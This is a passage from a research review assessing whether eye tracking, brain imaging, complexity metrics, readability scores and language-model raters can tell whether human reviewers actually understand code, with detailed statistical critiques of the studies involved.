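Some researchers try to make predictions about individual readers from the recordings. Fritz and colleagues used eye tracking, EEG and the skin's electrical activity to predict whether 15 developers found short C# programs difficult. Floyd and colleagues used fMRI to predict whether someone was reading code, reviewing a change to code or reviewing a change to prose. Neither group predicted whether the person understood the code.

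*Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026) describes a neural network trained to match a developer's gaze with the words and symbols on the screen, and to predict how well the developer understood the code and how difficult they found it. Researchers collected data from 27 people on 16 short tasks, at most 432 recordings in total. That is little data for making predictions about new people reading new programs.

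Even a fairly accurate model could be hard to use. Suppose 20 in 100 readers have misunderstood a function, which is about the share of confident but wrong readings in Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment. A model that catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the other readers would flag 32 people, 16 of whom had understood the code, and miss four who hadn't. An overseer would need to know both error rates, measured on readers and code that the researchers hadn't used to train the model.

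The system by Elfares and colleagues measures how long and how often a developer's eyes fixate, how far they jump and how much the pupils widen. If a measure crosses a threshold, the system sends GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, a prompt that describes this sign of difficulty and requests improvements to the code.

In one experiment, 25 people read three messy code snippets and improved each with a different version of a coding assistant. One version used prompts that the participants wrote, one used prompts based on their gaze, and one used a fixed prompt that always listed all four signs of difficulty. Participants understood the rewritten code more accurately when the prompts were based on their gaze (p = 0.012 against their written prompts and 0.014 against the fixed prompt).

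This suggests that the gaze measurements contain some useful information, but not that a reader who crosses a threshold has misunderstood the code. The thresholds are averages from an earlier study of novices reading well-structured code, so many novices would presumably cross them even on such code. The example prompts also describe the reader's general state without naming the lines that caused trouble. The experiment measured how well people understood the rewritten code, so it tested the assistant's prompts more than the inference from gaze.

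### What effort reveals about understanding

Peitek and colleagues' results give some support for using effort as a sign of difficulty. Snippets that produced more activity in the middle frontal, middle temporal and angular gyri had fewer correct answers, with taus between −0.58 and −0.63. Activity in the front of the default mode network correlated even more strongly with correctness, at 0.71. So when people are trying to solve a task, they understand code less well, on average, if it makes them work harder.

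It is much harder to infer understanding from low effort. A reader may find `count_high` easy because it is clear, because they have seen many similar functions, or because they only glanced at the names. Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of prior knowledge in *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension* and found that brain activity was lower when people could read top-down than when they had to work from individual statements. An expert and a careless reader could both have short fixations, narrow pupils and little brain activity.

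People may be especially likely to disengage when an AI system has written the code. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) found signs of lower engagement when people programmed with AI. It also found that skin signals correlated with performance only when people worked without AI.

More brain activity can mean that a snippet is hard when researchers compare snippets, but that a reader is doing well when they compare people. In Peitek and colleagues' study, the nine participants who solved at least 13 of the 16 tasks had stronger activity in Broca's area than the others, possibly because the weaker readers gave up before reaching the later stages of processing.

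People can also look at the right line without understanding it. In *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs* (2025), even participants who failed to find a bug had looked at the faulty line. Those who succeeded returned to the line or spent longer on it. They also made more regressions and shorter jumps, which are signs of difficulty in prose reading. Elfares and colleagues' system would partly treat these as signs of a struggling reader.

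Researchers can combine recordings of eye movements and brain activity with test answers. If a reader shows little effort and answers correctly, the code is probably clear to them. If they show little effort and answer wrongly, they may have skimmed the code or made a false assumption. A reader who works hard and still answers wrongly may lack some necessary knowledge, and the fixations might show where they got stuck. This seems a good way to study why code is difficult, but most of the evidence of understanding comes from the answers, and the recordings mainly help to explain them.

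It also helps to report viewing time and comprehension separately, because in a combined score a long and apparently attentive reading could mask a wrong answer. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) treats time spent viewing code only as a record of how developers used their time, since it doesn't show why they were reading or whether they understood, and assesses explanations separately.

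Gaze may be more useful for finding gaps in a review. If an overseer never looked at the test for `None`, someone should ask whether they know what happens to missing rows. Gaps in the gaze record still need careful interpretation, because the professionals in Busjahn and colleagues' experiment looked directly at only 41% of the words and symbols, and the software couldn't assign many of their fixations to a line.

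Researchers can also look for more specific brain signals. Peitek and colleagues cite fMRI studies that found activity in the right anterior insula when people spotted and confirmed a bug. A signal of recognition is closer to understanding than a general signal of effort. But a reviewer can mistakenly believe they have found a bug, so someone would still have to check whether they were right.

Asking readers how hard they found the code may give much of the same information as a brain scan at lower cost. In Peitek and colleagues' study, participants' complexity ratings after the scan correlated negatively with correctness (tau = −0.77) and with the signal from the front of the default mode network (tau = −0.69). The participants had already tried to solve every snippet, so their ratings were better informed than a first impression. However, the correlations only show that people as a group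 recognised which snippets were hard, and an individual can still be confident and wrong.

### Why these methods suit studies better than routine checks

Reading code in an fMRI scanner is very different from ordinary code review. The reader lies still in a noisy scanner and sees the code in a small mirror. Researchers avoid tasks that involve speaking, scrolling or typing, because these would move the head. People get restless after about an hour, which leaves time for 12 to 16 snippets of at most 30 lines. A 1,000-line program would fill at least 34 screens, which would take each reader three sessions at Peitek and colleagues' rate. Splitting the program across screens would also hide the connections between its parts, which are often what an overseer most needs to understand.

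Preparation adds to the work of a brain-scanning study. Siegmund and colleagues tested their materials on 50 people before they scanned 17. A team would have to repeat much of this work for every new program, and again whenever the program changed. Wyrich judged in 2023 that neuroimaging had produced little more than initial findings about brain activity during comprehension.

Eye trackers are more practical than brain scanners. Busjahn and colleagues recorded professional programmers in their offices or wherever else the programmers chose, although someone then had to correct the recordings by hand. Burelli and colleagues consider light, wearable sensors a reasonable alternative to brain scanners when a natural setting matters more than accuracy. Such sensors could help a research team compare two layouts or naming styles across many readers, because much of the noise in individual recordings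 averages out.

A routine check has to judge one person reading one program, so it can't average results across readers or programs. Overseers who knew that approval depended on gaze would also have a reason to change their behaviour, and could look at every line for the expected time without thinking about any of them. Asking them what `count_high` returns when the list contains a missing row takes less than a minute and doesn't need an eye tracker.

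## How well the metrics agree with tested comprehension

Researchers have mostly found that complexity metrics and readability scores agree weakly with the results of comprehension tests. If the agreement were strong, an overseer could rely on these quick calculations for most code and test readers only on the rest.

Checking whether readability metrics agree with comprehension requires results from readers. In *An Empirical Study of the Relationships between Code Readability and Software Complexity*, Alawad, Panta and colleagues (2019) compared metrics only with other metrics. They calculated six readability scores and two complexity metrics for 35 small Java programs. All 12 correlations were negative, from −0.12 to −0.50, and they concluded that complex code is less readable. But four of the six scores are formulas for English prose that go up as the text gets harder, so their negative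 correlations point to the opposite conclusion, that the more complex programs had easier text. Testing readers might have exposed this mistake.

### Comparing 121 metrics with readers' results

Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 metrics against 63 readers' answers, times and claims to understand the code. Of these, 105 describe the code itself, including cyclomatic complexity, Halstead's volume and the features of the main readability models.

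Another 11 metrics describe documentation. One adds up the votes on "how to" questions about a library class on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, on the theory that popular questions mean more help is available. The last five cover the reader's years of experience with programming and with Java, and how often other Java projects import the libraries in the code. These metrics were meant to account for code that depends on unfamiliar libraries, like the cookie snippet.

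The 50 Java methods came from ten well-known systems, five from each, and were 30 to 70 lines long, not counting blank lines and comments. An algorithm repeatedly picked the method whose metrics differed most from those already chosen, so the sample was varied. The readers were 38 bachelor's students, nine master's students, three PhD students and 13 professional developers. They produced 444 evaluations, about nine for each method.

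Many of the metrics measure nearly the same thing. Whenever two of them had a Kendall's tau of at least 0.7, the researchers dropped one, which left 73. They then calculated tau between each of these and five proxies for understanding:

| Proxy | Metrics with a tau beyond ±0.1 | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reader claims to have understood | 8 of 73 | −0.13 for the longest line, 0.13 for years of Java |
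| Time before that claim | 1 of 73 | 0.11 for the spread of conditionals |
| Share of correct answers | 13 of 73 | −0.16 for textual coherence |
| Correct answers, adjusted for time | 13 of 73 | −0.16 for the spread of conditionals |
| Reader is confident but wrong | 2 of 73 | 0.11 for the layout of literal values |

The "spread of conditionals", one of Dorn's Fourier features, reflects how irregularly conditions are distributed over the lines. No metric's correlation reached 0.3, the threshold for "medium" in the guidelines Scalabrino and colleagues use. Of the 73 metrics, 51 did not reach even 0.1 with any proxy.

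Textual coherence, which measures how much blocks of code share vocabulary, had the strongest correlation with correct answers. This correlation was also unexpected, since the researchers thought coherence would help, but readers gave slightly fewer correct answers about the more coherent methods.

Some of the weak correlations are probably due to chance as well. In a first round with 46 readers and 324 evaluations, ten metrics correlated with time at a tau above 0.1. After Scalabrino and colleagues added more readers, only one did. Readers gave fewer correct answers about methods with more parameters (tau = −0.13), a result that other evidence supports. Two of the five developers whom the researchers later interviewed complained about long parameter lists.

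### Combining the metrics

Because metrics that are weak alone might be useful together, Scalabrino and colleagues trained several kinds of model on combinations of them. The best model for predicting whether a reader would answer at least two of the three questions correctly had an AUC of 0.72 and misclassified 33% of the evaluations. About half of the evaluations met that standard, so always predicting the more common outcome would have been wrong about 49% of the time. The model did better than that, but still made too many errors for an overseer to rely on it.

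Other predictions were less useful. Models that predicted the share of correct answers were off by about one question in three on average. Predictions of reading time were off by about two minutes, when the average time was only 143 seconds. The best model for detecting cases where readers were confident but wrong found about half of them, and only about 31% of the cases it flagged were real.

Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the first 324 evaluations in 2018. They used LASSO, a form of regression that gives zero weight to metrics that add little, and reached an AUC of 0.64. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, Trockman's team found a small but significant correlation between code features and understanding, and thought that more data might make a useful metric possible.

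The two teams disagree more about what to expect next than about the results. Both found that combinations of metrics do better than single metrics, and the larger dataset produced a better model. But some of the predictive power may come from the reader's experience with Java rather than from the code. Scalabrino and colleagues also tested each evaluation with a model trained on all the others, including other people's results for the same method. A model applied to a new method would have no such results to learn from, so it would probably do worse.

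### Readers who wrongly believed they had understood

De Silva and colleagues later reanalysed 440 of the evaluations. Their counts show how far an overseer could trust a reader's own claim. In 136 evaluations the reader gave up, and in the other 304 the reader claimed to have understood:

| Correct answers out of three | Evaluations in which the reader claimed to have understood |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
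| One | 72 |
| Two | 138 |
| Three | 77 |

In 89 of the 304 cases where readers claimed to understand the code (29%), they answered fewer than two of the three questions correctly. They answered all three correctly in only a quarter of cases. The 29% is the safer estimate of how often readers wrongly believed they had understood, because one wrong answer doesn't prove that they misunderstood the code. For example, a reader could follow a method's logic without knowing what "CMS" stands for.

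In the interviews, one of the five developers said he had understood a method from an expense-tracking app. When the researchers asked him to describe exactly what it did, he noticed that he didn't know why it contained a `for` loop. Four of the five developers failed to understand the method with the lowest scores in the main experiment, yet two of the five called it understandable.

Even so, readers' claims of understanding were more informative than the metrics. If "I understood the method" counts as a prediction of at least two correct answers, it was wrong in 89 of the 440 evaluations, or 20%, compared with 33% for the best model. The comparison somewhat favors the claims, because Scalabrino and colleagues automatically gave zero marks to anyone who gave up. Still, it makes sense for an overseer to ask the reader before consulting a model built on dozens of metrics.

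### What a correlation of 0.16 means

A tau of 0.16 means that, ignoring ties, the metric and the test put 58% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

To compare this with other research, it helps to convert tau to Pearson's r. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the formula is:

r = sin(π × tau / 2)

A tau of 0.16 then corresponds to an r of about 0.25, or 6% of the variance. This conversion is rough because it assumes normally distributed data, and test scores with only four possible values are far from normal. The 6% may also be too high, because the researchers calculated 365 correlations (73 metrics times five proxies) and the largest of so many is probably partly due to chance.

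On the other hand, a noisy test makes any correlation look weaker than it is. Three questions can't measure someone's understanding of a 50-line method precisely, since a reader may guess right or stumble over a single word. Reliability is the share of the variance in test scores that comes from real differences in understanding and not from such noise. A standard correction estimates what r would be with a perfect test:

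corrected r = observed r / √reliability

Nobody knows the reliability of this test, because no reader took two different tests on the same method. If it were 0.5, correcting for noise in the test would raise r from 0.25 to about 0.35 (0.25 / 0.71), which would still account for only 12% of the variance in understanding.

### How much a metric could explain

A metric calculated from the code gives the same number for every reader, so it can predict only the part of the comprehension scores that depends on the method being read. Scalabrino and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of the size of that part.

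The average variance in the share of correct answers was 0.13 between readers of the same method and 0.12 between methods for the same reader. De Silva and colleagues' counts give a total variance of 0.14 for all the scores together. Suppose each score is the sum of a reader's general ability, a method's general difficulty and a remainder. The remainder includes both luck and a particular reader's knowledge of a particular method's subject. Then:

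readers + remainder = 0.13

methods + remainder = 0.12

readers + methods + remainder = 0.14

Subtracting the first two lines from the third gives a variance of about 0.01 for methods and 0.02 for readers, leaving a remainder of 0.11. Differences between methods account for only about 7% of the variance, so even a metric that captured a method's difficulty perfectly would correlate with individual scores at only about r = 0.27. Because the published variances have just two decimal places, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

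The metrics predicted individual readers' scores poorly, but perhaps nothing calculated from these 50 methods could have done much better, because most of the variation in scores came from how particular people coped with particular methods, and from the test.

A metric can correlate much more strongly with scores averaged over readers than with individual scores. If nine people read each method, the combined variance due to readers and the remainder falls from 0.13 to about 0.014, while the variance due to methods stays at 0.01. Method difficulty then makes up about 40% of the variance in the averages, and a metric with an r of 0.25 against individual scores would have an r of about 0.6 against the averages. Such a metric could help a team identify the functions most people find hard, but it could not tell an overseer whether one reviewer has understood one function.

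### Cognitive Complexity in ten studies

Averaging may partly explain why Muñoz Barón and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about Cognitive Complexity, which wasn't among the 121 metrics. They searched more than 7,000 papers and found ten studies with usable code and results. These covered 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations, around half of which are readability ratings that Buse and Weimer collected from students. Muñoz Barón's team averaged the results for each snippet before correlating them with its Cognitive Complexity, so the number of evaluations matters less than it seems.

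They then converted the correlations to Pearson's r where necessary and calculated a weighted average across studies. They expected higher complexity to go with longer times, fewer correct answers and lower ratings:

| Proxy | Studies | Snippets | Combined r | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Readers' ratings (higher means easier) | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
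| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

Muñoz Barón and colleagues call Cognitive Complexity the first validated metric, based only on code, that reflects at least some aspects of understandability. The results for time support this, since an r of 0.54 means that the metric accounts for about 29% of the variance in average times. But it accounts for less than 2% of the variance in correct answers, and in at least one study readers did better on the more complex snippets.

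The combined measure adds little to the evidence for time, since time is one of its two components. It also always gives a score of zero to the snippet with the most correct answers, even if that snippet took readers the longest, because the formula multiplies a snippet's relative time by its shortfall from the best correctness score in the study.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that complexity affects time more than correctness because readers compensate for harder code by spending longer on it. This seems plausible for experiments without time limits. An overseer with a queue of code to review often can't spend longer, so the same difficulty might cause mistakes. None of the combined correlations tests this directly.

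How well a metric agrees with tested comprehension probably also depends on the kind of question. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study by Kasto and Whalley, who compared metrics with students' answers in an introductory Java exam. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated significantly with how well students worked out a program's output, but no metric correlated significantly with how well they explained a program in plain English.

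A reader could answer Scalabrino and colleagues' questions about names and calls without tracing a branch, or get them wrong because they had never used a particular library, so metrics that count branches had little chance of predicting the answers. This is a limitation of the test, but also of the metrics, because an overseer needs to understand library calls as well as branches.

### The failed replication of 2025

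An Italian experiment from 2023 gave some hope that metrics could predict how long people need to fix bugs. Three master's students fixed bugs in 28 methods from two open-source Java projects, and models based on up to four metrics predicted their times with an average error of 27% to 32%. In *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues (2025) gave the same methods to seven undergraduates in Cyprus, who each tried to fix eight of them in a four-hour session.

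The researchers found no correlation between any metric and the time students took to complete the tasks. The best models, which used two metrics each, had average errors of 42% and 48%, even though these figures leave out the students' failed attempts.

Kapitsaki and colleagues think the experiments differed because of their readers. The three Italians had similar skills and performed about equally well, while the seven Cypriots did not. For example, one student fixed the method `findStringEnd` and three others failed. When several students fixed the same method, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest. The researchers also plotted Scalabrino and colleagues' data and found a similarly wide spread between people. They conclude that the effect of code shows up only when readers are alike.

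This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers inferred skill from the same times and failures they wanted to explain, instead of measuring it separately. The students also recorded their own times, and seven people are too few to rule out a modest correlation.

The metrics may have been of little use in both experiments, including the original. The paper's completion times for the 28 methods have a mean of 28.1 minutes and a standard deviation of 11.8. If the times are roughly normally distributed, guessing 28 minutes for every method would give an average error of about a third. An error of 27% to 32% is only slightly better, and 42% is worse.

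### Which differences between readers matter

Scalabrino and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that the effect of code is easier to see when readers are similar. The variance in correct answers for the same method was 0.11 among bachelor's students, 0.07 among professionals and 0.06 among master's students, compared with 0.13 across all participants. But adding people's positions to the models raised the correlation between predicted and actual shares of correct answers by only 0.02, and years of Java experience had a tau of just 0.13 with correct answers. Differences in position or years of experience are therefore probably not the ones that matter.

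The interviews suggest that specific knowledge matters more than years of experience. Scores had varied most on a method that sets up Hibernate, a database library, for a particular dialect of the query language SQL. Four of the five interviewed developers understood it in about two minutes. The fifth, who had no experience with SQL dialects, took five minutes. Scalabrino and colleagues suggest that future metrics should include both years of experience and whether the reader knows the topics in the code, such as a certain library or design pattern.

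That would help explain the large remainder in the variance calculation, since some of it presumably comes from people who know one topic and not another. It would also make the measure much less convenient, because a team could no longer run it on the code alone and would have to record what each reviewer knows.

### Narrow ranges and the influence of length

Experimenters usually choose code of similar length, which can hide a correlation that exists in code as a whole. Suppose a metric has an r of 0.6 with reading time across all code, but the snippets in a study vary only half as much on that metric. The correlation in the study is then:

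r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.6 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.36 + 0.09) = 0.35

where u is the spread in the study divided by the spread in all code. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same amount of scatter throughout.

This problem clearly affects the evidence on Cognitive Complexity. Only two of the ten studies included any snippet scoring above 15, the maximum SonarSource recommends, so they can't show whether 15 is a sensible limit. The problem is a weaker explanation for Scalabrino and colleagues' result. Their methods all had 30 to 70 lines, but Cognitive Complexity in their sample ran from 0 to 46 because the selection algorithm looked for extreme values on the metrics.

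Length can also create a correlation. Chin and Holmes measured how closely other metrics follow the number of lines in the 604,000 methods of their study. Here r² is the share of a metric's variance that a straight-line prediction from length accounts for:

| Metric | r² with lines of code |
|---|---|
| Characters | 0.91 |
| Identifiers | 0.86 |
| Halstead's measure | 0.83 |
| Calls to other code | 0.72 |
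| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.71 |
| Entropy | 0.58 |

Longer code takes longer to read, so metrics that grow with length tend to correlate with reading time. This could account for much of the 0.54 for Cognitive Complexity, because Muñoz Barón and colleagues didn't adjust for length. Chin and Holmes didn't measure Cognitive Complexity, but it may follow length as closely as cyclomatic complexity does, with an r of 0.84 (the square root of 0.71). If so, an r of 0.64 between length and reading time would be enough for length alone to produce the whole correlation, since 0.84 × 0.64 = 0.54. The link between the metric and length is presumably weaker within a single study, where snippets are more alike, so length may well not explain all of the correlation. A researcher could test this by checking whether the metric still predicts time among snippets of equal length.

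Dividing by the number of lines hides the effect of method length. In TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, the typical number of identifiers per line was 2.6 in short methods, 2.8 in medium ones and 2.9 in long ones. The average is nearly the same for a 10-line method and a 100-line one, although the reader has far more to keep track of in the longer method.

Small samples of code also make the findings less consistent. The Java methods in Chin and Holmes's data had 450 characters on average, with a standard deviation of 537. If an experimenter picks 16 methods at random, the standard error of their average length is 537 / √16, or 134 characters. Two experiments with 16 methods each could easily use quite different code and so give different results about which metrics matter.

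In the same data, among methods of the same length, comments tend to appear in the more complex ones. So if an experimenter compares existing code with and without comments and finds no difference in comprehension, the comments may still have helped, because the commented code may have been harder to begin with.

### Whether reviewed code is understood code

Chin and Holmes also treat their data as evidence about comprehension. They assume that someone must have understood the code in these 49 projects because developers maintain and review it.

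To support this premise, they read every project's contributor guidelines and looked for advice on review, style, testing and documentation. They also counted recent activity. For example, 381 people wrote 13,700 review comments in two years on grpc, a system for communication between programs that Google manages. Finally, they cite Piantadosi and colleagues' study of 25 open-source projects, in which little code started out unreadable and stayed that way.

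None of this shows that reviewers understood what they approved. Every project's guidelines covered at least one of the four topics, but that topic could have been style or testing rather than review. Comments on a change are evidence that someone looked at it, but a reviewer can comment on a name or a missing test without working out what the code does. Piantadosi and colleagues studied readability, which Scalabrino and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of understanding.

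Chin and Holmes's readers also give a direct reason for doubt. In 89 cases they said they had understood a method but then answered fewer than two questions correctly, even though they presumably knew after the first method that questions would follow. A reviewer who approves a change makes a similar claim, usually without facing any questions. Reviewers may be wrong less often because they know their own projects much better than the participants knew the code in the experiment, but Chin and Holmes have no data on this.

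Even if someone did understand every method in the dataset, it contains no failures to compare with the successes, and no record of how long anyone took to understand a method. Chin and Holmes can show that complexity metrics grow with length, which is useful for designing experiments. But they can't show that length makes code harder to understand, although their summary of findings lists length as harmful to comprehension.

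A researcher could test the premise with fairly little effort by picking recently approved changes from a few of these projects and asking the reviewers what the code returns for an unusual input, or what happens when a library call fails. The share of wrong answers would give a first estimate of how often reviewers approve code they don't understand. The study would also provide test results from people who know the project and had a real reason to read the code, which Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment lacks.

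## Predicting comprehension with trained models and language models

Scalabrino and colleagues tried to use models to predict how well readers would do on one method at a time. De Silva and colleagues call this absolute prediction and think it is unnecessarily hard. They propose relative prediction, in which a model predicts which of two snippets readers will find easier, or that they will find both equally easy.

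For `count_high`, an absolute model might predict that most readers will answer at least two of three questions correctly. A relative model might predict only that readers will do better on `count_high` than on some other function. The relative model doesn't need to predict how hard the questions are or how generously people use a rating scale, because these affect both functions.

Some absolute models use regression to predict a number instead of a class. De Silva and colleagues cite regression models by Lavazza and colleagues that predicted comprehension time from metrics such as cyclomatic complexity, with an average error of about 30%. These models presumably come from the Italian experiment that Kapitsaki and colleagues failed to replicate. De Silva and colleagues left comprehension time out of their own experiment because it varied so much between readers.

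### Absolute and relative prediction on the same data

De Silva and colleagues tried both kinds of prediction on 150 Java snippets, made up of 50 methods from Scalabrino and colleagues and 100 snippets from Buse and Weimer. These came with about 12,500 human measurements, but 12,100 are students' readability ratings, and only 440 evaluations include test answers.

The researchers compared ten types of model. Seven were conventional machine-learning models, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and XGBoost, which builds trees that correct earlier trees' errors. The eighth was a neural network, and all eight learned from up to 84 features of the code. The other two were the language models GPT-5.4 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which received instructions but no rated examples.

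Each type of model predicted both the average result for a snippet and the results of individual readers. To predict individual results, the models also received a few facts about the reader, such as years of Java experience.

The researchers compared every model with two simple baselines. One always gives the same answer, usually the most common one, and the other guesses at random in proportion to how common each answer is. They then calculated how far the model beat the better baseline:

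relative improvement = (model's F1 − baseline's F1) / baseline's F1

F1 here is an average over all the possible answers, weighted by how common each one is. The table shows the best model for each measure when the models predicted average results:

| Measure | Absolute: baseline | Absolute: best model | Relative: baseline | Relative: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of correct answers | 0.629 | 0.661 | 0.440 | 0.886 |
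| At least two of three answers correct | 0.513 | 0.530 | 0.406 | 0.876 |
| Reader claims to understand but gets a question wrong | 0.507 | 0.677 | 0.382 | 0.914 |
| Readability rating | 0.395 | 0.422 | 0.487 | 0.897 |

Only 48% of the absolute models beat their baseline, compared with 96.8% of the relative models. The largest average improvement was 33.4% for the absolute models, on the third measure, and 159.8% for the relative models, when the neural network predicted which of two methods would have more readers answer all three questions about it correctly.

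The scores of 0.661 and 0.886 are not directly comparable, because the two tasks have different possible answers and some answers are much more common than others. In 82.5% of the evaluations, the reader did not get all three questions right, and a model that always predicts this outcome for individual readers has an F1 of 0.746. When a relative model compares two methods on the same measure, using averages, the better baseline has an F1 of only 0.359. An F1 of 0.7 would therefore be below the baseline in the first task and nearly twice the baseline in the second.

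Relative improvement deals with this only partly, because a low baseline leaves more room to improve. The largest possible improvement is 34% from a baseline of 0.746 and 179% from a baseline of 0.359. It is fairer to compare how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score each model closes. The relative models are still far ahead on this comparison. On the third measure in the table, the best relative model closes 86% of the gap and the best absolute model closes 34%.

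### Reasons to doubt the size of the advantage

These results seem almost too good. In Scalabrino and colleagues' data, a method's difficulty seems to account for only about 40% of the variance in scores averaged over nine readers. A model that measured difficulty perfectly would then correlate with those averages at about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) and put about 72% of pairs in the right order, or about 76% at the upper end of the estimate. But the best relative model has an F1 of 0.886 for the number of correct answers, which De Silva and colleagues take to mean that it is right in eight or nine cases out of ten.

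The way they built the pairs may be part of the explanation. They count 2,500 pairs from 50 methods, which is 50 × 50, so the total includes each method paired with itself. They sensibly kept the methods in the test pairs separate from those in the training pairs. With ten-fold cross-validation, this leaves five methods in each test set, which make 25 ordered pairs. If the tests kept the self-pairs, five of these 25 would be easily spotted ties. The other 20 are ten different pairs, each in both orders, so the ten test sets together would contain about 100 different pairs.

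It is also odd that models could rank methods so well but score them so badly, given the same features and readers. Anyone with an accurate ranking model could estimate a new method's score by comparing it with methods whose scores are known.

De Silva and colleagues checked whether the results depend on how they define a tie. In the main experiment, one reader's answer could decide which method counted as easier. They therefore repeated it, treating methods as tied if their averages differed by no more than 0.11 or 0.22, roughly one or two readers out of nine. With the larger margin, 65% of pairs were ties on whether readers claimed to have understood, so many methods had originally counted as easier because of only one or two readers' answers.

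The random forests still beat the baselines in this check, but some of the other figures can't be right. For the share of readers with three correct answers, the paper gives a baseline F1 of 0.669 and a 165.9% improvement for XGBoost. That would make XGBoost's F1 1.78, which is above the maximum of 1.

Relative prediction may well be easier than absolute prediction, but these models need testing on new methods before a team relies on them. The advantage was also smaller for individual readers. Relative models improved on their baseline by more than absolute models did in 48 of 70 combinations of model and measure. For individuals, the best relative models had F1 scores between about 0.55 and 0.76.

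### Why the easier snippet may still be too hard

Even with a perfect ranking, an overseer wouldn't know whether the better of two snippets is good enough. In De Silva and colleagues' data, about half or more of the readers answered all three questions correctly for only two of the 50 methods. So in most pairs, most readers didn't fully understand the "easier" method.

De Silva and colleagues surveyed 38 software practitioners, who seemed to recognise this difference. For refactoring, 21 preferred relative predictions and six preferred absolute ones. For understanding existing code, where there may be nothing to compare it with, 16 preferred absolute predictions and six relative ones. But most of them had not used such tools and were judging them from a description.

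A developer could use a relative model to check whether refactoring made code clearer. However, De Silva and colleagues did not test pairs of snippets that do the same job, and readability models did poorly on refactorings in Fakhoury and colleagues' study.

### Language models as readability raters

A language model can rate code without training on human ratings, and it can respond to names and comments that complexity metrics ignore. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, asked two recent language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to score the readability of 1,100 pieces of code that people had already rated. They asked each model three times and averaged the scores.

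The table gives Spearman's rho between the scores and the human ratings, with Posnett's three-feature formula from 2011 for comparison. The last column is a model that Wang and Barr built themselves:

| Code that people rated | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Posnett's formula | Wang and Barr's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buse and Weimer's 100 snippets | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Dorn's 360 samples | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
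| Scalabrino and colleagues' 200 methods | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 304 Java classes (Schnappinger) | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 119 Java snippets (JetBrains) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Wang and Barr's own 17 programs | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol was about as good as Posnett's formula. The formula has an unfair advantage on Buse and Weimer's snippets, because Posnett and colleagues developed it using the ratings of those snippets. Even so, a rho of 0.21 is low, given that the average student in Buse and Weimer's study had a rho of 0.55 with the group's averages.

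One of these snippets opens a menu for an item in a table. The students gave it an average of 2.6 out of 5, which put it in the bottom sixth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave it 17 out of 20 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18. GPT-6.1 Sol identified the one-letter name `p`, the unexplained true-or-false arguments and the long final line as problems in its explanation, but barely lowered the score for them. An overseer might learn more from the explanation than from the score.

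The language models did much better at comparing versions of the same code. Wang and Barr took 200 classes from well-maintained projects and made each one worse in up to 13 ways, for example by removing comments, shortening names or inserting unrelated code. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the damaged version a lower score in 95.5% of the Java cases and 92.7% of the Python cases. Posnett's formula did so in only 33.5% and 46.0%, which is worse than chance. This is consistent with the rise in its score for `count_high` when single letters replaced the names.

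This supports the idea that comparison is easier than scoring, though Wang and Barr acknowledge that much of the damage was obvious. Most real refactorings are subtler. Wang and Barr also assumed, without asking anyone, that people would find every damaged version less readable.

Wang and Barr's own model uses language models as measuring instruments instead of asking them for an opinion. It is a linear formula with 11 features, five of which depend on surprisal:

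surprisal = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability a language model gives to the next token, based on the preceding code. In one method, Wang and Barr replaced a variable's name with vague, misleading and scrambled alternatives, and the surprisal rose progressively. The formula also shows how much each feature lowered the score.

The result is promising, but the 0.64 may be somewhat too high because Wang and Barr chose the 11 features using all six datasets. Surprisal could also mislead an overseer of AI-written code. A language model tends to write code that is predictable to similar models, so its code would probably score better whether or not people find it clear. Studies such as *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) already use readability scores to compare AI-written and human-written code.

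### Predicting what one reader will think

An overseer may care more about one reviewer's opinion than about an average. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to predict whether a particular person had found a snippet unreadable, neutral or readable. On Scalabrino and colleagues' 200 methods, GPT-4o was right 44% of the time, while a version of their feature-based model trained on other people's ratings was right 58%.

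The researchers then showed GPT-4o three of the person's own ratings as examples, but it still did no better than the feature-based model. Three examples are very few, and the ratings may be partly random, which would limit how reliably any model could predict them. Vitale and colleagues took 384 pairs of ratings from each of two datasets, each pair given by one person, and looked for anything in the code that could explain the ratings. They found nothing for 32% of the pairs in Buse and Weimer's data and 23% in Scalabrino and colleagues'. In one case, a student had called one snippet neutral and a very similar one readable, though the student may have had a reason that Vitale and colleagues missed.

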